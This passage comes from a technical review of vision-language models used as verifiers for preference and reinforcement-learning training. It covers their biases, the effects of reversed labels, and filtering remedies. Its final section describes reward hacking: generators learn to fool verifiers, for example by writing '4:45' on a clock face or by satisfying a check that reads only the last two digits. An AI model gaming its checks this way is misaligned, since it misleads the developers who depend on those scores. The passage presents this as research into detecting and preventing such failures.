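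The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the verifier correct both answers against the picture, merge them into one reference text, and compare each original answer with that text. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% overall, and from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where the less informative answer was better, which is still worse than random guessing. It also takes about twice as long. A simpler version, in which the verifier writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, lowered overall accuracy to 65.1% because the verifier rejected true details that its own answer had left out.

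### Removing the evidence

*MM-JudgeBias* tests whether verifiers use all of their inputs by changing one or two of them. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave 26 models a question, a picture and an answer, and asked for a grade from 1 to 10. The benchmark has about 1,800 examples and covers nine types of bias, each with its own change to the input. Five of the changes should lower the grade, because they remove or replace something the verifier needs. For these, the score is the average of

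$$\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}$$

where $y$ is the original grade and $\hat y$ the grade after the change. If an answer gets 9 with its picture and 7 with a black rectangle in its place, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A score of 1 means the grade fell all the way to 1.

| Change to the input | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
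| No question | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Black picture and no question | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Nearly every model detected when an answer did not fit the question, which requires only the text, but many missed when an answer did not fit the picture. GPT-5.1 gave fairly high grades to answers that came with neither a question nor a picture. These models, all from 2025, differ enough that a strong general model may be a poor verifier.

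The other four changes should not affect the grade. They add a caption that repeats what the picture shows, attach an irrelevant picture to a text-only task, alter the picture's appearance without changing its content, or print words from the question on the picture. The models did better on these, with average scores of 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no change in the grade.

A verifier may have no sensible grade to give when the picture is black, so Lee and colleagues let three models decline to grade. The models declined between 7% and 26% of the examples, and the remaining grades showed the same pattern. Instructions to inspect the question, picture and answer in turn raised one Qwen model's overall score from 0.660 to 0.726, but LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, improved only from 0.647 to 0.653. Larger models did not always do better either, since the 72-billion-parameter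 LLaVA-Critic scored slightly lower overall than the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Order, length and self-preference

The order effect can be very large. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) measured it for edited pictures. Swapping the order of two edits changed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while repeating the identical request changed 10.5%. The usual correction is to keep only the pairs with the same winner in both orders. This removes the order-dependent labels, but with a verifier this unstable it also removes most of the pairs.

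Their study also tested whether irrelevant information changes a grade. Telling the verifier that most other evaluators had liked an edit raised the grades from all five models. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed the grades more than adjusting the brightness of the whole picture did. Developers should therefore keep model names, earlier scores and watermarks out of the verifier's input where they can.

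Like text verifiers, VLMs are biased toward long answers. On the pairs Zou and colleagues used, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 33 points higher when people preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one. Developers usually correct for this by comparing answers of similar length, as Yu and colleagues did for RLAIF-V. But when Zou and colleagues equalized the lengths, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell only from 59 points to 45, so a short answer can still win by stating a specific falsehood.

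Self-preference is harder to measure because a model might prefer its own answers when they are in fact better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Lee and colleagues had models grade answers from three models, including their own, and found that the graders tended to favor their own answers. The standard precaution is to use a verifier from a different model family than the generator. This doesn't protect against agreement bias, which Andrade and colleagues found even when the agent and the verifier were unrelated.

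### What VLMs see badly

Verifiers give some wrong verdicts because they misread the picture, and spatial relations are a clear weak point. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), three VLMs answered 90,833 yes/no questions about pictures, with "uncertain" as a third option. All three gave the same answer to 61.7% of the questions, ranging from 52.8% for spatial relations to 68.6% for whether an object was present. When the study drew pairs of questions at random, the majority answers matched the dataset's labels on both questions for 87.0% of the counting pairs but only 49.7% of the spatial pairs. Some of the labels were wrong, so not every mismatch was a VLM error.

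Verifiers count small numbers of objects well. Bhatnagar's two automatic verifiers, a VLM and an object detector, counted accurately up to five but not at six or seven, so the study's prompts asked for at most five of anything. *FineGRAIN*'s VLM-based verifier agreed with people on counts nearly as often as people agree with each other, although its average agreement over all kinds of failure was only 67.4%. A verifier is therefore fairly reliable on a checklist question about two mugs, but not on one about seven.

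Faults in small text and fine structure cause a different problem, because the VLM often detects them but doesn't penalize them enough. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's ratings of how relevant a picture was to its prompt correlated closely with people's (0.70), but its ratings were too lenient on unreadable text, misaligned layouts and glitches along object edges. *FineGRAIN* reports that VLMs often overlooked distorted human bodies, and sometimes detected the distortion but attributed it to an optical illusion.

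A verifier can pass a wrong step because it misreads the problem. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers that grade each step of a solution to a math problem with a diagram. One verifier rewarded a step that relied on a cylindrical hole the diagram didn't contain. A verifier that misreads a length can also penalize a correct step.

Their remedy checks the visual claims separately. The generator lists the visual fact each step depends on, such as "the radius is 2". Another model extracts facts from the picture, and a matching rule gives each claim a support value between 0 and 1. The reliability of the whole solution is roughly the geometric mean of these values, so a single invented fact lowers it sharply. When reliability is low, the method moves both good and bad grades toward neutral for steps that depend on the picture. This raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score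 for judging steps from 58.5 to 65.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.1 to 68.6, on a 0 to 100 scale that combines precision and recall. Deliberately corrupting the extracted facts made the results steadily worse, which is good evidence that the facts produced the gain.

### Why asking again often doesn't help

Rerunning a text verifier doesn't remove a bias it shows every time, and the same is true of a VLM, because repeated sampling reduces only random error. Suppose a verifier answers "yes" to a question about a particular picture with probability $\theta$ each time, and let $t$ be 1 if the condition is met and 0 if it isn't. The average of $n$ independent answers has an expected squared error of

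$$(\theta - t)^2 + \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. If the picture shows a blue plate and the verifier answers "yes, there is a bowl" 80% of the time, the error is 0.80 with one answer and 0.65 with 16, and it can never fall below 0.64. If a verifier answers without writing out its reasoning, its probability of "yes" is $\theta$, so reading that probability removes the random part without sampling.

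A majority vote can even reduce accuracy, because it makes the verifier's most likely answer more likely. A single answer about the plate is wrong 80% of the time, and the majority of nine answers is wrong 98% of the time. If single answers were right 70% of the time, the majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time. Andrade and colleagues found that, on failed web tasks, the chance of sampling a correct verdict was only 48% on average, which explains why voting achieved so little.

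Order bias is systematic in the same way. Qwen3.5-Plus gave consistent answers about nine times out of ten when the order was fixed, so a developer who only repeated the request would have thought the verifier was reliable. Swapping the order exposed the problem because the order was causing the error.

Using a different verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Bhatnagar found that two more VLMs, one from another family and one four times as large, passed the same kind of wrong pictures. An object detector is less similar to a VLM, and it passed only 13.6% of the wrong pictures that the first VLM had picked. The VLM passed 34.7% of them. If the two had made independent errors, 4.7% of the pictures would have passed both. The actual figure was 11.0%, so when the detector missed a fault, the VLM usually missed it too.

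*Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) found even more overlap in place recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same location. Conventional methods had also accepted 99% of the false matches that VLMs accepted. Some cases are hard for every automatic method, and a person who checks a sample of the chosen outputs is more likely to find them.

### Correct outputs that fail

A stricter verifier produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Requiring both the detector and the VLM to pass a picture cut the share of wrong picks that passed from 34.7% to 11.0%, but it also cut the share of correct picks that passed from 95.0% to 77.9%. If these rates held and only 20% of the pictures were good, the stricter rule would raise the share of passing pictures that are good from 41% to 64%.

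The loss is more serious when it falls mainly on unusual pictures. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures. In one example, the prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

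| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |

The table shows how often each one put the correct picture first. The models scored each picture separately, and ties counted as failures, so some failures would produce no preference pair rather than a reversed one. Even so, the gap between people and GPT-5 is large. Roy and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 such pairs, and it put the correct picture first at least 91% of the time in every category. But it agreed only weakly with people's choices, so it may have learned the benchmark's pattern more than how to check a picture against its prompt.

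An overall pass rate can hide this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator makes 80 typical and 20 unusual correct pictures, and the verifier passes 95% of the typical ones but only half of the unusual ones. It passes 86% of the correct pictures overall, but the unusual share falls from 20% of the correct pictures to about 12% of those that pass. A best-against-worst rule can also put an unusual correct picture on the rejected side of a pair, and training then pushes the generator away from it.

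False negatives also do the most harm on prompts where correct outputs are rarest. In the earlier example of eight candidates that each have a 10% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct output was 57%. If the verifier passes only half of the correct outputs, the chance of getting a correct output that passes falls to 34%, and the developer has to sample about twice as many candidates to restore the 57% chance.

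## What do wrong labels do to the model trained on them?

A verifier's mistakes reach the generator through the preference pairs. When a pair's labels are reversed, DPO trains the generator to favor the worse response. At the start of training, the reversed pair has exactly as strong an effect as the correctly labeled pair would have had, but in the opposite direction. Random reversals mostly slow training down, because the correct pairs outweigh them, but if the reversals follow a pattern, the generator learns it. Training can then seem to succeed, because scores may rise on the training prompts while they fall on new ones.

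### How a reversed pair acts on the generator

Each pair changes the generator's parameters in proportion to

$$u = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The gap $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved the generator toward the chosen output, and $\rho$ is the ratio from the DPO loss. Reversing the labels flips the sign of both the bracket and $\Delta$. Before the first update, $\rho$ equals 1 for every output, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the weight $\sigma(0)$ is one half whether or not the labels are reversed. The first update from a reversed pair is therefore the correct pair's update with the opposite sign.

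Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on pairs of answers with different numbers of bold section headings. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it was 6.1. No training answer had more than three headings, so the model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the examples.

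Suppose every pair gives the same training signal when labeled correctly, and the verifier independently reverses a share $r$ of the pairs. The correct pairs contribute $1-r$ of the signal and the reversed pairs contribute $-r$, which leaves $1-2r$. Lin measured a reversal rate of 12% in one set of labels, which would leave 76% of the signal, while a rate of 50% would leave none.

Reversals also gain influence as training succeeds. Once the generator favors the right output by a gap $\Delta$, a correct pair has the small weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, because it has little left to teach. The reversed pair has the weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which is larger by a factor of

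$$\frac{\sigma(\beta\Delta)}{\sigma(-\beta\Delta)} = e^{\beta\Delta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, the factor is 2.7. A gap of 10 is not extreme, since making each token of a 100-token answer about 10% more likely produces it. At that gap, a 12% reversal rate leaves 55% of the signal that clean labels would give. Correctly labeled and reversed pairs balance when the factor reaches 0.88/0.12, at a gap of about 20. Below that gap, training still pushes the generator toward the better output, so random reversals limit how strongly it comes to prefer that output without making it prefer the worse one.

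Other studies of random errors reached similar conclusions. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed a simplified model of DPO and related methods. In this model, if good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart and there is enough data, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the share of wrong labels gets close to half. If the outputs are harder to tell apart, tolerating the same share of wrong labels requires much more data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested language models and found that raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points when the share was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

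Lin cautions that $1-2r$ describes how much of the signal cancels but doesn't predict accuracy. Real pairs differ in the size and direction of their updates, and a verifier's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose 10% of the pairs for a set of picture prompts depend on the position of an object, and the verifier reverses 80% of those pairs and about 4% of the rest. The overall reversal rate is still about 12%, but for the position pairs $1-2r$ is −0.6, so the generator learns to put the mugs on the wrong side of the bowl.

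### Silent negative transfer

Lin measured the effect of a real verifier's errors. In the experiments, a frozen Gemini model scored a VLM's four answers to each question about a picture. Lin used the questions' answer key to analyze the verifier's labels and to train other generators on correct labels for comparison.

The method worked on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, Qwen3-VL-4B went from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 questions it had trained on, and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 new ones.

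Lin then applied the same recipe to MMMU, which has exam questions in 30 subjects, using three generators and two verifiers. One version of the experiment tested each generator on its training questions, and the other trained it on 700 questions and tested it on 200 held-out ones. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the results of a remedy described below.

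| Generator and verifier | Training questions, verifier's labels | New questions, verifier's labels | New questions, correct labels | New questions, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.7 | −2.3 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.5 | −1.7 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
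| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.3 | +0.5 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.2 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| Average | +3.5 | −1.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 |

In what Lin calls silent negative transfer, a verifier that improved a generator on one task made generators worse on another. A developer who looked only at results on the training questions would have seen a gain.

The evidence that the gains failed to carry over is stronger than the evidence of harm. A drop of 1.4 points is about three questions out of 200, and more than half of the total drop comes from the last row. Without that row, the average change is −0.7 points.

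### Labels that point the wrong way, and lessons that don't transfer

Correct labels raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on new ones. Even with a perfect verifier, most of the gain would have disappeared on new questions. The verifier's errors turned the remaining 0.8-point gain into a 1.4-point loss.

Lin separates these two causes by comparing gradients. Let $g_V$ be the direction in which the verifier's labels push the generator, $g_P$ the direction in which correct labels for the same training questions would push it, and $g_Q$ the direction in which correct labels for the new questions would. Then

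$$F = \cos(g_V, g_P), \qquad T = \cos(g_P, g_Q)$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means they partly oppose each other. Wrong labels lower $F$, which Lin calls gradient fidelity. $T$, gradient transferability, is low when learning from the training questions helps little with new ones.

In the worst case, the two angles add up. If $\arccos F + \arccos T$ is less than 90°, a small enough step along $g_V$ must reduce the DPO loss that correct labels would give on the new questions. For the MathVista set-up, $F$ was 0.76 and $T$ was 0.78, which give angles of 40.5° and 38.7°. They total about 79°, so the condition holds. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU, the values were 0.38 and 0.31, and the angles total about 140°. That total doesn't settle whether a step would help, since the two deviations might partly cancel.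 The measured cosine between $g_V$ and $g_Q$ was −0.13, so training on the verifier's labels pushed the model slightly away from what would help on new questions. By the end of training, the cosine fell to −0.22.

However, a favorable direction at the start doesn't guarantee a better model. In that MMMU set-up, correct labels had a positive $T$ of 0.31, but training on them lowered accuracy on new questions by 2.0 points. The measurements also require correct labels for both sets of questions, so they can help explain a failure, but a developer who has no answer key can't use them to predict one.

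### Keeping pairs with a reliable chosen answer

Lin's remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating, keeps a pair only if the verifier scored the chosen answer highly, usually at least 0.9 out of 1, and ignores the rejected answer's score. The reasoning is that training makes the chosen answer more likely, so its correctness matters most. For any fixed number of pairs, keeping those whose chosen answers are most likely to be correct gives the highest chosen precision. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the answers correctly.

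The usual margin rule keeps pairs with a large gap between the two scores. Lin compared the two rules on the MMMU labels for Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Share of pairs kept | Chosen precision, high chosen score | Chosen precision, large gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Filtering by gap made the chosen answers slightly less reliable. Easy questions probably explain much of this. If all four answers to an easy question are right and score about 0.95, the gap is tiny and the margin rule drops the pair. If the best answer to a hard question scores 0.6 and another scores 0, the rule keeps the pair. The gate keeps the first pair and drops the second, so some of its precision may come from pairs in which both answers are right. A model can learn little about correctness from those pairs.

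But the gate also removed reversals. It kept 121 of the 230 pairs eligible for training in this set-up, which raised chosen precision from 0.41 to 0.64 and lowered the reversal rate from 12.0% to 4.6%. Only 17 of the 109 discarded pairs had a correct chosen answer. The generator produced at least one correct answer for just 58% of the questions, so chosen precision could exceed 0.58 only if the gate dropped questions.

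The exact threshold mattered little. In one run, any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the score on the training questions by 10 to 11 points, compared with 2 points without the gate. Keeping only the top 20% of pairs raised precision to 0.92 but reduced the gain to about 7 points, presumably because too few pairs remained.

On new questions, models trained on the filtered labels did better than those trained on the unfiltered ones in all six set-ups. Lin notes that six wins out of six would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but the set-ups share 200 test questions and reuse generators and verifiers, so they aren't six independent trials. On 300 new questions from ScienceQA, another set of questions with pictures, training on all the pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while training on the filtered pairs raised it by 2.3.

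### Correcting the loss instead of dropping pairs

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. If $L$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labeled and $L'$ is the loss with its labels swapped, their method, rDPO, uses

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

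Let $A$ be the loss with the correct label and $B$ the loss with the wrong one. The numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B$ when the label is right and $(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A$ when it is wrong. When we average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the $B$ terms cancel and leave $(1-2\varepsilon)A$, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ recovers the loss for clean labels.

In theory, training on noisy labels takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean ones, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. That is 1.7 times as many at a 12% error rate and 25 times at 40%. In a test with 40% of labels reversed at random, a model trained to write positive movie reviews reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1 with rDPO and 0.88 with ordinary DPO.

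The correction works only on average, because the method can't identify which pairs are mislabeled. It raises the weight of every pair by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so on pairs with reversed labels it pushes the model in the wrong direction more strongly than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

rDPO's central assumption also poorly fits a verifier whose mistakes follow patterns. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a reversal depended on the content of the pair. rDPO held up better than DPO there but still lost accuracy as reversals increased. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to the length of the answers, which created a false preference for short ones. Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

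GAPO, the method proposed in that paper, makes no assumption about the kind of error. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens most when the model's parameters change slightly. In the length test, its performance fell gradually and it remained the best method. But it only partly identifies the wrong labels. In a test with 20% of labels reversed at random, only 30% of the labels were reversed among the 20% of pairs with the lowest weights.

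Lin compared several of these approaches on held-out MMMU questions, using Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Except for the untrained model, each figure is an average over three training runs:

| Training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5% |
| DPO on all pairs, correct labels | 51.2% |
| rDPO | 52.0% |
| DPO, each pair weighted by the chosen answer's score | 52.4% |
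| DPO on pairs with a high chosen score and a low rejected score | 52.7% |
| Imitating the chosen answers from the gated pairs | 53.1% |
| DPO on the gated pairs | 54.0% |
| DPO on the gated pairs, correct labels | 54.8% |

The gate did best among the methods that need no answer key. It also did better than training on all the pairs with correct labels. Its labels can't be more accurate than correct ones, so much of its benefit must come from the choice of training questions. Using correct labels on those same questions added only another 0.8 points.

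The gate's lead over rDPO is 2 points, or about four of the 200 test questions. All three runs used the same questions, so they show how much the result varies with chance during training, but not with the choice of questions. Lin trained the two larger generators only once per set-up. The study did not try repeated rounds of labeling and training, or open-ended tasks such as generating pictures.

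### Must the chosen output be good?

Several results for text support focusing on the chosen output. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed dropping pairs with poor chosen answers during training. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers, while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers raised it by only about 1 point.

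Geng and colleagues found that preference training can work even when the chosen answers are fairly weak. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on its standard dataset, which has answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Training helped less when the chosen answers came from a model far weaker than the one being trained, but once they were about as good as the trained model's own answers, improving them further made little difference.

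The type of task may explain why Lin's results seem to call for a stricter standard. An exam answer is right or wrong, and a model trained on a preference between two wrong answers mostly learns style. But an essay or a picture can be better without being perfect. A picture that meets five of six conditions is a useful chosen output if the rejected one meets three. A strict gate that requires all six would discard that pair, and on hard prompts it might discard nearly every pair.

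Gap filtering also has support outside exam questions. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), an image generator improved faster and ended up better when trained on the pairs with the largest gaps in ImageReward score than when trained on all pairs or on those with the smallest gaps. Pairs with small gaps also gave poor training results in the text experiments by Xiao and colleagues. A large gap is useful when the scores track quality and small differences are mostly noise. Lin's figures show that developers shouldn't assume these conditions hold for a new verifier or task.

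### Checking a label set before training

Adding more AI labels doesn't make up for their errors. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 1,250 pairs labeled by people and a growing number labeled by a frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The VLM had agreed with people on about 80% of a sample of pairs. With ordinary DPO, the generator's PickScore was 21.76 with the human labels alone, peaked at 21.82 with about 8,000 AI-labeled pairs added, and fell to 21.69 with 98,000.

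These differences are small, but so is the whole range of scores, since training on 5,000 human labels gave 21.88. When the researchers used the human labels to correct the loss, much as Xia and colleagues did for text, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 no matter how many AI labels they added. The correction requires the human-labeled pairs to be representative, and the researchers usually picked them at random.

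Checking a random sample is also the simplest way to find out how good the labels are before training. The developer draws pairs from the final dataset because filtering can change the error rate. People see each prompt with its two outputs in random order, without the verifier's labels, and record whether each output is correct and which is better. Comparing their answers with the labels gives chosen precision and the reversal rate.

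If $n$ sampled pairs have a reversal rate $\hat r$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r\,(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and a measured rate of 10%, the margin is about plus or minus 4 points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes 800 pairs. For a chosen precision near 50%, 200 pairs give a margin of about 7 points. A sample of 200 is enough to detect a change as large as the drop from 12.0% to 4.6% reversals in Lin's data, but not a change of 2 or 3 points. At about 20 seconds per clip, the pace of the video annotators in Du and colleagues' project, checking both items in 200 pairs would take a little over two hours.

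The checkers should also note which condition decided each pair, because an average can hide a systematic error. In the earlier example, where the verifier reversed 80% of the pairs about position, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 pairs about position, 16 of them reversed. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to show that the labels for position are worse than random. The developer could then drop all the pairs about position or have a different verifier check position.

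Even a perfect audit can't show whether correct lessons will carry over to new prompts. To test that, the developer has to set aside some prompts before training, then have people grade the trained generator's responses to them or check the responses against an answer key, rather than use the same verifier.

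## What happens when the generator learns to exploit the verifier?

In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) tried to get an image generator to draw an analog clock showing exactly 4:45. A frozen VLM answered the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", and a search method adjusted each unfinished picture to make "yes" more likely. The search found pictures with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the VLM gave them high scores even though the hands didn't show that time.

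The researchers first tried a longer question that ruled out such tricks. This worked when there were only a few to rule out but became unreliable with four or more conditions. Splitting the question into simpler ones proved more robust. They asked whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9 and whether the second hand pointed at 12, then added up the scores. Written digits don't help with any of these questions.

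This search took place at generation time, so the generator itself didn't change. Searching hard for a high VLM score can also give good results. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, Sabour and colleagues generated 256 pictures per prompt and kept the ones a VLM scored highest. A different VLM judged that the selected pictures met 73.8% of the test criteria, compared with 61.8% without selection. By that second model's judgment, most of what the search found was real improvement.

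Training can do more lasting damage, because rewarding a trick makes the generator more likely to use it again, including on other prompts.

### How training finds a false positive

A generator can learn to produce a verifier's false positives without any insight into the verifier, because training makes any high-scoring output more common. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures contain a trick that always gets the top score, and the developer chooses the highest-scoring of eight pictures for each prompt. The trick will then appear in about 8% of the chosen pictures. If each round of training raised the generator's own rate to match the chosen pictures, the trick would appear in 47% of those chosen in the second round and 99% in the third. Real training wouldn't copy the chosen pictures so exactly, but the rate can still climb quickly.

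With one fixed set of pairs, the process stops after the first step. The verifier never scores the generator's later outputs, so the generator gets no reward for a trick that is missing from the pairs. This limits exploitation but doesn't prevent it, because the generator can still learn any trick the pairs contain. It can also go far beyond its examples, as happened with bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

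Each new round of sampling and labeling produces outputs that the verifier may misjudge. Online reinforcement learning repeats this process after every batch, often for thousands of steps. The training experiments below are all online, so they put the generator under more pressure to exploit the verifier than training on a single set of preference pairs would.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this pressure makes a model worse. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct output, correct outputs make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. Training pushes $p$ up, but correctness falls whenever

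$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss from wrong outputs taking a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is the gain from more outputs being acceptable. For example, if $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up by 10 points and the share of correct outputs falls from 40% to 36%.

The share $q$ of accepted outputs that are wrong can keep growing because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, and the updated model then generates the next batch of training examples. Its growth also depends on how the model's outputs are related, since a change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones can favor accepted errors even more or work against them. In a small simulation, reward and correctness both improved when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong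 at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These thresholds are specific to that simulation, but they suggest that a verifier is safer with a generator that is already good at the task.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct. The experiment shows how complete the failure can be, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens, because the researchers deliberately made the verifier easy to exploit and first trained the model on a mixture that included wrong answers the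 verifier would accept.

### Flawed pictures with high scores

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same failure in image generation. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro online with four rewards: HPS, a reward model that predicts which pictures people like; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

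Training with the HPS reward led to vivid, over-saturated colors, while training with Grounding DINO or ORM led to plain scenes with the objects in the center. Training on one kind of reward usually improved similar scores and lowered others. But all four rewards produced pictures with structural flaws, called artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

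To see why training didn't remove these flaws, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt, and checked which one each scoring method preferred. A tie counts as half right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Scoring method | What it measures | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
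| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | presence of objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
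| Artifact check | visible flaws | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Verifiers with similar accuracies can have different problems. Grounding DINO scored both pictures equally in 71% of the pairs, so it rarely provided a training signal against flaws. When its scores did differ, the clean picture usually scored higher. HPS almost always scored one picture higher, but its choice was close to random. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than not, so training on either could make flaws more common.

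The last row shows the researchers' remedy. A frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers a yes/no question about whether the picture contains unintended flaws, and the score is the probability of "no". An automatic procedure started with a simple question and repeatedly reworded it to separate about 200 labeled pictures more accurately. The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, since the researchers tuned the question on a similarly small set of pictures.

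They then added the check to each reward and trained the generators again. GPT-4o graded the realism of the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world:

| Reward used in training | Small model | Small model, with check | Large model | Large model, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
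| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

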